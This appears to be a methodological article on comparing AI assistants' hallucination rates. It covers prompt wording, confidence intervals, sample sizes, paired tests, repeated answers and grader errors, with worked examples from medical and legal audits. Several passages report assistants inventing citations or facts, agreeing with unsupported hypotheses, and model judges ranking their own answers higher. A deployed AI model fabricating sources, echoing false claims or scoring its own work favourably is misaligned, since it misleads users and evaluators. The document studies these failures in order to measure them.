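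Hua and colleagues' own human graders found that wording still affects individual answers. For 73% of 300 questions, the answer was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all of them. For the other 27%, correctness depended on the template. Overall accuracy stayed nearly constant because gains on some questions largely cancelled losses on others. A tester who reports only the average may therefore miss that a user's phrasing can determine whether they get a right answer.

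The experiment also tested only changes in format and paraphrasing. For SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, most of the templates put a line such as "Channel your inner detective" before the question. None of the templates introduced a false premise or allowed the model to abstain. The study also didn't count fabrications separately from other wrong answers. In the programming study, a language model assessed the meaning of each response, so rigid word matching can't explain why false premises raised the hallucination rate from 5% to 54%.

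### Which prompts to use

A tester can use one prompt for every system, find the best prompt for each system, or average the results over many prompts. These methods can rank different systems first from the same responses, as in the invented hallucination rates below. Each row gives the rates for one wording of the same questions.

| Wording | General assistant | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 13% |
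| B | 11% | 19% |
| C | 18% | 15% |
| D | 19% | 17% |
| Average of the four | 17% | 16% |
| Best for each system | 11% | 13% |

When both systems get the same prompt, the specialist wins by seven points under wording A and the general assistant wins by eight under wording B. This policy shows which system does better with a particular prompt, which is what a hospital needs to know if its software puts every question into a fixed template. For anyone else, the result may reflect the template more than the systems. The tester should at least write the prompt before seeing any results, and shouldn't borrow it from one of the vendors.

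The general assistant wins by two points if each system gets its best prompt. Comparing best prompts shows what the systems can do after tuning, which is useful to a developer choosing a model to build on. It is also the right way to test whether specialised training helps, provided the tester tries the same number of prompts on each model. The tester has to choose the prompts on one set of questions and measure the hallucination rates on another. Otherwise, the winning prompt will look better than it is, because the lowest of several measured rates is usually low partly by luck.

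Ordinary users are unlikely to find the prompt that works best. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can write variations of a prompt but can't predict which will work best, so users who ask the assistant to improve a question still need to test the different wordings.

Averaging over many prompts estimates what people get when they phrase questions in their own way, and here the specialist leads by one point. The estimate depends on which wordings are chosen. Twelve polite paraphrases by a language model won't represent hurried doctors who leave out words and assume things that aren't true. Testers can get a better estimate by collecting wordings from real requests and using the same ones for both systems. Four wordings of one question still don't count as four independent questions.

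Comparisons should report the average hallucination rate across prompt wordings together with the range. An assistant that hallucinates on 10% of questions under every wording is easier to rely on than one whose rate varies from 2% to 18%, although both may average 10%. Results for questions with false premises should go in a separate table, like those for other unanswerable questions.

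## How many questions and repetitions does a comparison need?

Even in a fair comparison, one assistant can score better by chance. The tester asks only a few of the questions people might ask, and an assistant may answer the same question differently next time. If two hallucination rates differ by a few percentage points, another set of questions could easily reverse their order. The tester can't eliminate this uncertainty, but can calculate how large it is and how many questions would reduce it to an acceptable level.

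### What 30 hallucinations in 100 answers show

An assistant that hallucinates in 30 of 100 answers has a measured rate of 30%, but its true rate across all the questions the tester sampled from could be noticeably higher or lower. If the true rate were 22%, most samples of 100 answers would contain between 14 and 30 hallucinations. If it were 40%, most would contain between 30 and 50. A count of 30 is at the edge of both ranges, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 40%. If many testers each drew their own 100 questions and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

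The formula behind this interval is Wilson's, from 1927. With *p* for the measured rate, *n* for the number of answers and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Answers | Hallucinations | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 15–52% |
| 100 | 30 | 22–40% |
| 500 | 150 | 26–34% |
| 2,000 | 600 | 28–32% |

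Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many answers.

A vendor may report that its product didn't hallucinate once in 50 questions. If the true rate were 6%, the chance of 50 answers without a hallucination would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%, so the result is still compatible with a rate near 6%. (The Wilson interval extends slightly further, to 7%.) As a rule of thumb, the highest rate compatible with zero hallucinations is 3 divided by the number of answers. To show that its rate is below 1%, the vendor would need about 300 answers without a hallucination.

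Many testers use a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which comes from the central limit theorem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for tests of language models. For 30 hallucinations in 100 answers, it gives 21% to 39%, which is close to Wilson's result. For no hallucinations in 50 answers, it gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the product never hallucinates.

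Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests in which they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, the resampling method from the comparison of medical models, also gave intervals that were too narrow on small sets. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's formula or a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every rate as equally likely. Their main simulations also drew the true rates as if all were equally likely, which favours the Bayesian method, but in further checks with other assumptions that method generally did no worse than the simple formula. The disagreement with Miller matters little for a test of 1,000 questions or more, unless hallucinations are very rare.

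These formulas don't account for unrepresentative questions or grading mistakes. A vendor who asks 2,000 easy questions gets a narrow confidence interval around a hallucination rate that is too low.

### Planning for a gap worth finding

Before the test, the tester should decide how small a gap would matter to a buyer. Testers usually plan for a 5% significance test with 80% power. The first figure means that if the two systems have the same true rate, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The second means that if the gap is real and as large as planned, the test will find it 80% of the time. When the systems answer separate sets of questions, the number needed for each is

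*n* = [1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true rates and *m* is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% test and the 80% power.

| True hallucination rates | Questions per system |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 20% and 30% | 294 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,094 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |

Halving the gap between two assistants' hallucination rates from 10 percentage points to 5 nearly quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. Distinguishing rates of 5% and 10% takes fewer questions than distinguishing 20% and 25%, because the number of hallucinations varies less from sample to sample when they are rare.

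The table assumes that every response counts towards the rate. If the tester instead calculates the rate over attempted questions only, and a specialist product abstains on 60% of questions, the tester needs to ask it 735 questions to collect 294 attempts.

### Asking both systems the same questions

A paired comparison needs far fewer questions. Imagine that a general assistant hallucinates on 30% of questions and a specialist product on 20%. On 15% of the questions only the general assistant hallucinates, and on 5% only the specialist does. On the other 80%, either both hallucinate or neither does. Those questions favour neither system, so the comparison depends on the 20% where they disagree. With *s* for the share of disagreements and *d* for the gap, the number of shared questions needed is

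*n* = [1.96√*s* + 0.842√(*s* − *d*²)]² / *d*²

For *s* = 0.20 and *d* = 0.10, this gives 155 questions, about half the 294 per system that an unpaired test needs. The size of the reduction depends on how often the systems fail on the same questions.

| Share of questions on which the systems disagree | Shared questions needed to tell 20% from 30% |
|---|---|
| 10% (every disagreement goes the same way) | 77 |
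| 20% | 155 |
| 30% | 234 |
| 38% (the systems' failures are unrelated) | 296 |

Pairing gains nothing in the last row. Miller expects even unrelated models to do badly on many of the same questions, so pairing will usually help. A specialised model and its base model probably share more failures than two unrelated products do, so comparing them should take fewer questions, and it also isolates the effect of training. A pilot with 50 questions gives a rough estimate of how often two systems disagree.

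If two systems answer the same 200 questions and their results differ on 20% of them, a test has 80% power to detect only accuracy gaps of about 9 points or more. The Vals AI study therefore couldn't reliably rank legal products whose accuracy scores ran from 78% to 81%.

An exact method for small paired tests needs no special software. If the two systems were equally good, each question on which only one of them hallucinates would be like a coin toss. If there are 10 such questions in a test of 50, and the general assistant hallucinates on 8 of them, its rate is 12 points higher than the specialised assistant's. But ten coin tosses give a split of 8 to 2 or worse, in either direction, 11% of the time, so the gap could easily be luck.

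To use pairing, a reader needs the results for each question, or at least the number of disagreements each way, not just two overall percentages. Miller asks testers to publish the average difference between the systems' scores, its standard error (a measure of uncertainty) and the correlation between the scores.

### Why repeats and paraphrases aren't new questions

A tester who has only 50 good questions may be tempted to write five versions of each and report 250 answers. But if an assistant invents a trial in response to one wording, it's more likely to do so in response to the next. The within-question correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. At 0, one answer gives no hint of whether the next will contain a hallucination. At 1, every answer to a question gets the same grade. With *v* versions of each question, the effective number of independent answers is the total divided by

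1 + (*v* − 1)ρ

which statisticians call the design effect. For five versions and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 250 answers are worth about 83. Writing more versions of the same 50 questions could never raise this above 100. The next table shows four ways to collect 250 answers from an assistant with a hallucination rate of 30%, again with a correlation of 0.5.

| Questions × versions | Worth this many independent answers | 95% margin of error |
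|---|---|---|
| 250 × 1 | 250 | ±5.7 points |
| 125 × 2 | 167 | ±7.0 points |
| 50 × 5 | 83 | ±9.8 points |
| 25 × 10 | 45 | ±13.3 points |

Repeats still help when questions are scarce, for example because a specialist has to write each reference answer. With fifty questions, a single version of each would give a margin of 12.7 points, and the four extra versions reduce that by about 3 points. The tester should average the grades for each question and treat that average as one result. Miller warns that pooling all the answers as if they were independent gives the wrong standard error.

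He also advises against lowering the temperature to make repeated answers agree. The tester would then be measuring an assistant with different settings from the one people use. In one of his examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the variation between questions, because the model always gets right the questions it used to get right 60% of the time and always gets wrong those it used to get right 40% of the time.

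Miller gives a formula that combines pairing with repetition. At 80% power and a 5% test, and with the same amount of randomness in both systems, it becomes

*n* = 7.85 × (ω² + 2σ²/*K*) / δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect, ω² measures how much the difference between the systems varies from question to question, and σ² measures how much one system's score varies between answers to the same question. *K* is the number of answers each system gives to each question. Increasing *K* shrinks only the σ² term, while adding questions reduces the effect of both.

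In his worked example, he assumes that repeated answers don't vary (σ² = 0) and calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. From this he suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. But he mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between the two systems' scores. Each system's scores have a variance of 1/12 and the correlation between the systems is 0.5, so the difference has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. With that correction, the formula gives about 730 questions.

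For hallucination tests, 1,000 questions is still more likely to be too few than too many, because answers to the same question vary. Miller derives σ² = 1/6 for this variation when answers are graded right or wrong and questions range evenly from impossible to easy. At that value, a test with one answer per question needs about 3,630 questions. Collecting ten answers per question reduces this to about 1,020, but each system then has to produce 10,200 answers. If grading costs more than writing questions, the tester should write more questions and collect fewer answers to each.

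### Questions that share a source

Different questions can also be related. A legal test may ask five things about the same case, and an assistant that confuses the case with another is likely to get all five wrong. Claims from a single answer are related in the same way. Miller showed on real tests how much ignoring such groups underestimates the standard error. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the groups tripled the standard error, so the questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. For 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error increased by a factor of 1.9.

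Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, examined how well testers can predict this loss of precision. His first test used school mathematics problems that a program generates from templates by changing details such as the numbers. He repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded a small model's score. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. With the 10 templates, the usual 95% interval, which ignores the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

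Resampling whole templates instead of single problems raised the share of intervals containing the true score to just 85% when there were only ten templates. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from a pilot on separate questions and widened the interval by the square root of the design effect. The widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. The pilot supplies information about differences between templates that a test with few templates can't provide.

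The simple design effect predicted the growth in standard deviation less accurately, giving a factor of 2.8 for the ten-template test when the measured factor was 3.5. Drawing 100 templates at once used up so much of the limited pool that those scores varied unusually little. Allowing for this raised the prediction to 3.5.

How much grouping matters depends on the material. In the mathematics test, templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in results. Qiu also examined 129 public submissions to a programming test with tasks from 12 software projects, where the project typically accounted for only 3% of the variation. As far as these studies show, nobody has published comparable figures for hallucinations in law or medicine, so a tester would have to run a pilot to estimate them. Until then, it is safer to take one question from each of 100 cases than ten questions from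 each of ten cases.

### Comparing many systems

Ten systems make 45 pairs. If all ten had the same true hallucination rate and the tester compared every pair at the 5% significance level, an average of about two pairs would appear to differ. The chance of at least one such false difference is a little over 60%. A news report about the best and worst of ten assistants usually describes the pair with the largest difference due to chance.

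The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each pair needs a p-value below 0.05/45, or about 0.001. Holm's method is less strict but protects equally well against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first that misses its threshold. Both methods require more questions. Under Bonferroni's, telling 20% from 30% takes about 630 per system instead of 294.

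Subgroups add to the problem. Testing all 45 pairs separately in five medical specialties requires 225 tests, and using several definitions of the hallucination rate multiplies that number. A hospital that wants to know whether one specialist product beats one general assistant can avoid most of the problem by specifying that comparison and its measure before the evaluation. It can still report the other results as leads for a later evaluation.

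### Five chatbots and 50 health prompts

Tiller and colleagues (2026, *BMJ Open*) audited five general-purpose assistants: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. In February 2025 they gave all five the same 50 prompts, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They worded the prompts to push the assistants towards misinformation, and two experts from each field rated the responses. A response counted as "problematic" if it could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or to harm. Such a response may contain no hallucination, because it can mislead by what it leaves out.

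Experts rated 49.6% of the 250 responses problematic, including 19.6% that they rated highly problematic. LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says*, a Press Association report, ranked Grok worst, with 58% of its responses problematic, followed by ChatGPT with 52% and Meta AI with 50%. It didn't mention that the differences between the five assistants were not statistically significant (p = 0.566). If the assistants were equally good, differences at least this large would occur by chance more than half the time.

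Grok's 58% represents 29 responses and Meta AI's 50% represents 25. If we treat the two sets as separate samples, the 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from about −12 to +28 points, so Grok could be much worse than Meta AI or somewhat better.

Both assistants answered the same prompts, so a paired test would be more sensitive, but even that couldn't have established a difference. Grok gave four more problematic responses, and the evidence for a difference would be strongest if the assistants disagreed on only four prompts, with Grok giving the problematic response each time. If the two were equally prone to problematic responses, all four would still fall on the same assistant 12.5% of the time by chance, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

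The study's one significant result about an individual assistant was that Grok gave more highly problematic responses than expected (p = 0.038). This is weak evidence, because Bonferroni's correction for five assistants would require a p-value below 0.01. BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026), reports that 29 of Grok's 50 responses were highly problematic, but all five assistants together gave only 49 such responses. The published test statistic fits a count of 15 for Grok, so the 29 must include responses rated "somewhat problematic".

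A non-significant result doesn't show that the assistants were equally good either. With 50 prompts each and rates near 50%, an unpaired test has 80% power only for gaps of about 28 percentage points or more. The audit was better suited to finding which prompts cause problems. Open-ended prompts produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic responses, and the assistants did much better on vaccines and cancer than on nutrition. All five assistants now have newer versions.

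A comparison needs fewer questions when the gap between assistants is large. Siebielec and Raciborski (2026), in *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, asked four assistants 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination. Gemini did best, with 98% correct, and ChatGPT did worst, with 86%. The differences among the four were significant (p = 0.0049). The confidence interval for the gap between Gemini and ChatGPT is roughly 4 to 20 points, but it doesn't correct for choosing the best and worst assistants after seeing the results.

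Many medical audits are smaller still. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (2026) put 11 queries about a wrist injury to four assistants, once each. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave 4 responses with an inaccurate or misleading statement, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. But no errors in 11 queries is still consistent with a true error rate as high as about 24%, and a paired test of 4 against 0 again gives a p-value of 12.5%. *Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine* (2026) compared five assistants on 15 questions, using a statistical model that accounts for which answers belong to the same question. That analysis is appropriate, but 15 questions can't represent all of preventive medicine.

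### Answers that change from day to day

A single run can also mislead because an assistant may answer the same question differently each time. Mesut Cicek and his colleagues took 719 hypotheses from business research papers and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether the research supported each one. In 2025 it was right 80% of the time, according to *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* (The Brighter Side of News), but it was right all ten times for only 72.9% of the hypotheses. For some hypotheses, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

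Those 7,190 answers contain much less information than 7,190 answers to separate questions would. If the 80% is an average over all ten runs, the published figures imply that they were worth at most about 1,070. Consistency also isn't a sign of accuracy. The model recognised only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses, as SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT Was Asked the Same Question 10 Times. The Answers Kept Changing* also reports, so it often agreed with false statements, and an assistant that does this can give the same wrong answer in all ten runs.

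In October 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a benchmark that put the same questions to leading assistants every day for ten weeks. Staff graded repeated responses to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID, on five criteria: consistency, factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, and civic responsibility.

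The assistants answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive ones, but some answers changed from day to day. According to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, the charity asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok when England last won a major football trophy. Several of them correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, on some days but answered 2022 on others.

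Other errors came from changing facts. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. On 4 August, Gemini reported that 12,210 people had crossed the Channel in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, but had not subtracted the arrivals on 1 August itself. A tester who asked only on 4 August would have recorded an error that might not have appeared on another day.

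Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks gives 1,540 answers per assistant. With a within-question correlation of 0.5, these would carry about as much information as 43 independent answers, so even such a long benchmark can't rank assistants by their overall hallucination rates. Repeating the questions can show which answers are unstable. If an assistant gets a question wrong on 30% of days, and the days are independent, three daily runs will miss the problem about a third of the time, and ten will miss it about 3% of the time.

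An assistant's answers can change over time for reasons other than randomness. In an earlier trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked assistants about false claims shortly before it published its own articles on them. Some assistants corrected their answers days later, often citing those articles. An assistant that searches the web can therefore improve within days without any change to its model. To separate randomness from other causes, a tester can ask each question several times within an hour and repeat this on later days. Disagreement within the hour points to randomness. If the answers agree within each hour but change between days, the search results, the model or the facts have probably changed.

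To compare overall hallucination rates, the tester should spend more on new questions than on repeating the same questions on extra days. Suppose the budget covers 600 graded answers per system, and answers to the same question on different days have a correlation of 0.5. Asking 200 questions on each of three days would then give about as much information as 300 independent answers, while asking 20 questions on each of 30 days would give about as much as 39.

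## How do grading errors distort a comparison?

Asking more questions reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct a grader's mistakes. If a grader marks accurate answers as hallucinations, the measured hallucination rate will be too high whether the tester asks 100 questions or 10,000. Grading errors distort a comparison most when the grader makes more mistakes about one assistant than about the other.

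### What experts, models and lookup programs miss

The simplest grader is a program that looks up each citation in a database. It can find an invented case, but it can't check whether a real one supports the claim. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An assistant says yes and cites the federal rule that sets a 30-day deadline for civil appeals. The rule is real and on topic, but another part of it allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The program would pass the citation, and a reader who had already waited 40 days might give up an appeal they could still file.

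Lookup programs can also flag real items as fabricated when their database lacks them. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, the Princeton study of automatic checkers, the free database CourtListener returned nothing for 132 genuine citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as hallucinations and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A legal product with a paid database may cite obscure decisions that free databases don't hold, so this kind of error could make the product seem to fabricate more than a chatbot that cites only famous cases.

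Experts can read the source and judge whether it supports the claim, but they overlook errors in long answers. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students in medical fields, AI researchers and GPT-5 check the same chatbot answers section by section. Medical experts then reviewed 834 sections. In nearly all of these, the human checkers had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. In about 70% of the comparisons between a human checker and an expert, the checker had seen no error but the expert found one. GPT-5 missed an error that the expert found in 21% of the sections and raised a false alarm in 7%. The 70% figure is higher than the rate at which people miss errors in ordinary answers, because the reviewed sections included 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged.

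Showing human graders a model's suggestions can help. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), this raised recorded errors from 1,627 to 2,131. But the suggestions may also influence the graders. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reports that when models and human annotators disagreed, the people who settled the disputes mostly sided with the models. It notes that the models' written reasons may have swayed them.

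Language models can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but they sometimes penalise cautious answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's grades with human labels for 1,853 answers. The model missed only 4 of 873 incorrect answers but flagged 83 of 980 correct ones (8.5%) as incorrect, typically because they were hedged or incompletely worded. These figures exclude 147 answers that the model flagged at first and cleared on a second check, so a single pass would probably have produced more false alarms.

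Model judges may also overlook bad citations. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges strongly disliked answers whose citations didn't match the claims, but model judges showed no such strong effect. Three of the four models tested favoured longer answers.

### Measuring agreement between graders

If two people grade the same answers separately, their disagreements show how much the results depend on the grader. In the 2024 legal study, Magesh and colleagues had a fourth person regrade 48 responses without seeing the original grades. The new grades matched the original ones for 41 of the 48 responses (85.4%).

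Some of this agreement would occur even if both people graded at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The legal study reported a kappa of 0.77, which implies that the graders would have agreed on about 37% of the responses by chance and achieved 77% of the possible improvement over that. With only 48 responses, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 73% to 93%.

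Cecil and Freedman's first checkers also agreed 85% of the time, but their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two graders, was only 0.15. They marked errors in about 10% of their judgements, so two people marking errors at random at that rate would have agreed about 82% of the time, mostly that there was no error. When at least one of two checkers marked an error, both did so only 13% of the time. A vendor who reports 85% agreement without kappa or the counts could be describing either situation.

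High agreement between graders doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both can overlook the same error. Experts can also disagree after careful review. Two of Cecil and Freedman's medical experts agreed 81% of the time when they reviewed the same section, and two professional fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time.

### Hiding which assistant wrote the answer

A grader who expects a specialist product to be more reliable may check its answers less carefully. Blinding is meant to prevent this by hiding which assistant wrote each answer. In its legal comparison, Vals AI removed identifying details, including links to the products' own databases, but kept public links so that graders could check sources. Graders might still have guessed that an answer full of links to open websites came from ChatGPT and that one without links came from a legal product. Removing links also makes an answer harder to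 check.

House style can also reveal which assistant wrote an answer. One assistant may always begin with a short conclusion, while another adds a standard disclaimer. The tester can put every citation into the same plain format and remove standard phrases, but shouldn't rewrite the answers, because that could add or remove errors. After grading, the tester can ask the graders to guess which assistant wrote each answer. If there are two assistants and the guesses are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

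Model graders also need blinding. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that they favoured answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an ordinary person or a language model.

Models still favour their own answers when names are hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then rank all the answers without seeing who had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. Answer quality can't explain this gap, because every model ranked the same text. Revealing the names reduced the bias by 0.09 positions.

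These rankings reflected overall quality, so they don't show how often a model would overlook its own hallucinations. The bias also varies by model. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high for their quality, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. Choosing a grader from a company that made neither assistant is a sensible precaution, but a tester can't be sure the grader is independent if a specialist vendor doesn't disclose its underlying model. Using several graders from different companies reduces the risk.

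### Testing models as citation checkers

The Princeton researchers tested citation checkers on 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used chatbots, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 model-written descriptions of court decisions. The planted errors included citations that led to no case or to a different one, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misrepresentations of what the court had decided. The test used 390 of the 1,300 items, and most of the models tested could search legal databases and the web.

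Two measures describe a checker's performance. Recall is the share of real errors that it finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%. Solving the formula for precision gives

0.550 × 0.844 / (2 × 0.844 − 0.550) = 0.41

so only about 41% of its flags were right. For every 100 real errors, it found 84 and raised about 123 false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8, found only 63 but raised about 20 false alarms, which gave it a higher F1 score of 68.8%. A tester who simply counted flags would record about 207 errors with GPT-5 and 83 with Claude Code, when the true number was 100.

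Precision also depends on how common errors are. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset contained an error. If only 5% did, and GPT-5 flagged sound citations at the same rate, its precision would fall to about 10%. A checker with such low precision would greatly exaggerate the hallucination rate of an accurate legal product.

GPT-5 found only 53% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack them. It found 83% of the misrepresented decisions, none of which a lookup program would catch. The models also found more than ten citation mistakes that the lawyers had made in the original briefs. A scoring system that recognises only planted errors counts these as false alarms.

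### When the grader is harder on one assistant

Suppose a general assistant and a specialist each give 1,000 answers, and each hallucinates in 100 of them. A model grader catches 85% of the hallucinations from both. It wrongly flags 5% of the general assistant's other answers but 15% of the specialist's, perhaps because the specialist hedges more or cites obscure documents.

| | General assistant | Specialist |
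|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations caught | 85 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Sound answers wrongly flagged | 45 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| Measured hallucination rate | 130/1,000 = 13% | 220/1,000 = 22% |

The specialist appears much worse although the two are equally reliable. With this many answers, the difference would easily pass a significance test, and asking more questions would only make the false result look more certain.

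Grading errors distort a comparison less when their rates are the same for both assistants. If the grader missed 15% of each assistant's hallucinations and wrongly flagged 5% of its sound answers, true hallucination rates of 10% and 20% would appear as 13% and 21%. The measured gap would be 8 percentage points instead of 10, but the assistants would still be in the right order.

### Correcting the measured rate

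Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. If *m* is the measured hallucination rate, *s* the share of hallucinations the grader catches and *f* the share of sound answers it wrongly flags, the estimated true rate is

(*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This gives (0.13 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 10% for the general assistant and (0.22 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) = 10% for the specialist.

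To estimate *s* and *f*, the tester needs people to grade a separate sample of answers from each assistant. If the tester used the average false-alarm rate of 10% for both assistants, the corrected rates would be 4% and 16%, and the false gap would widen from 9 points to 12.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which grading errors reversed the ranking of two models. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Applying a shared correction widened that gap to 33 points. Mistral Large could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Another Google model, Gemma 4 31B, also graded Gemma 3 too harshly, so graders don't always favour models from their own company.

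Fiedler got better results with PPI++. This method starts with the hallucination or error rate that people find in the checked sample. If the model grader flags more answers in that sample than in the rest of the test, the sample probably contains unusually many errors, so the method lowers the estimate somewhat. The adjustment is small when the grader is poor. In the biology case, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 14 points.

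The next table compares the methods' approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the invented assistants. In this example, people grade a random sample of each assistant's answers, and the model alone grades another 1,000.

| Answers checked by people, per assistant | Human grades alone | Correction formula: general / specialist | PPI++: general / specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 | ±6.3 / ±10.6 | ±4.3 / ±5.1 |
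| 400 | ±2.9 | ±3.9 / ±6.2 | ±2.3 / ±2.7 |

With this grader, the correction formula is less precise than using the human grades alone. PPI++ is more precise than either, but 1,000 extra model-graded answers improve the specialist's estimate only slightly. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested their correction on human preferences between chatbot answers. None of the seven model graders they examined made it more precise than human grading alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on an easier test.

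A tester who can have people check 400 answers per assistant should therefore do so, even if a model grades everything else. The sample should be random, because checking only the answers that the grading model flagged would hide the hallucinations it missed. Fiedler also asks testers to publish the grader's error rates for each assistant, with confidence intervals.

All these methods treat the human grades as correct. If people overlook errors as often as Cecil and Freedman's first checkers did, the corrected rates will be too low, possibly by more for an assistant whose long answers make errors harder to spot. At least two people should separately grade each answer in the sample, without knowing which assistant wrote it, and then return to the sources to settle disagreements.
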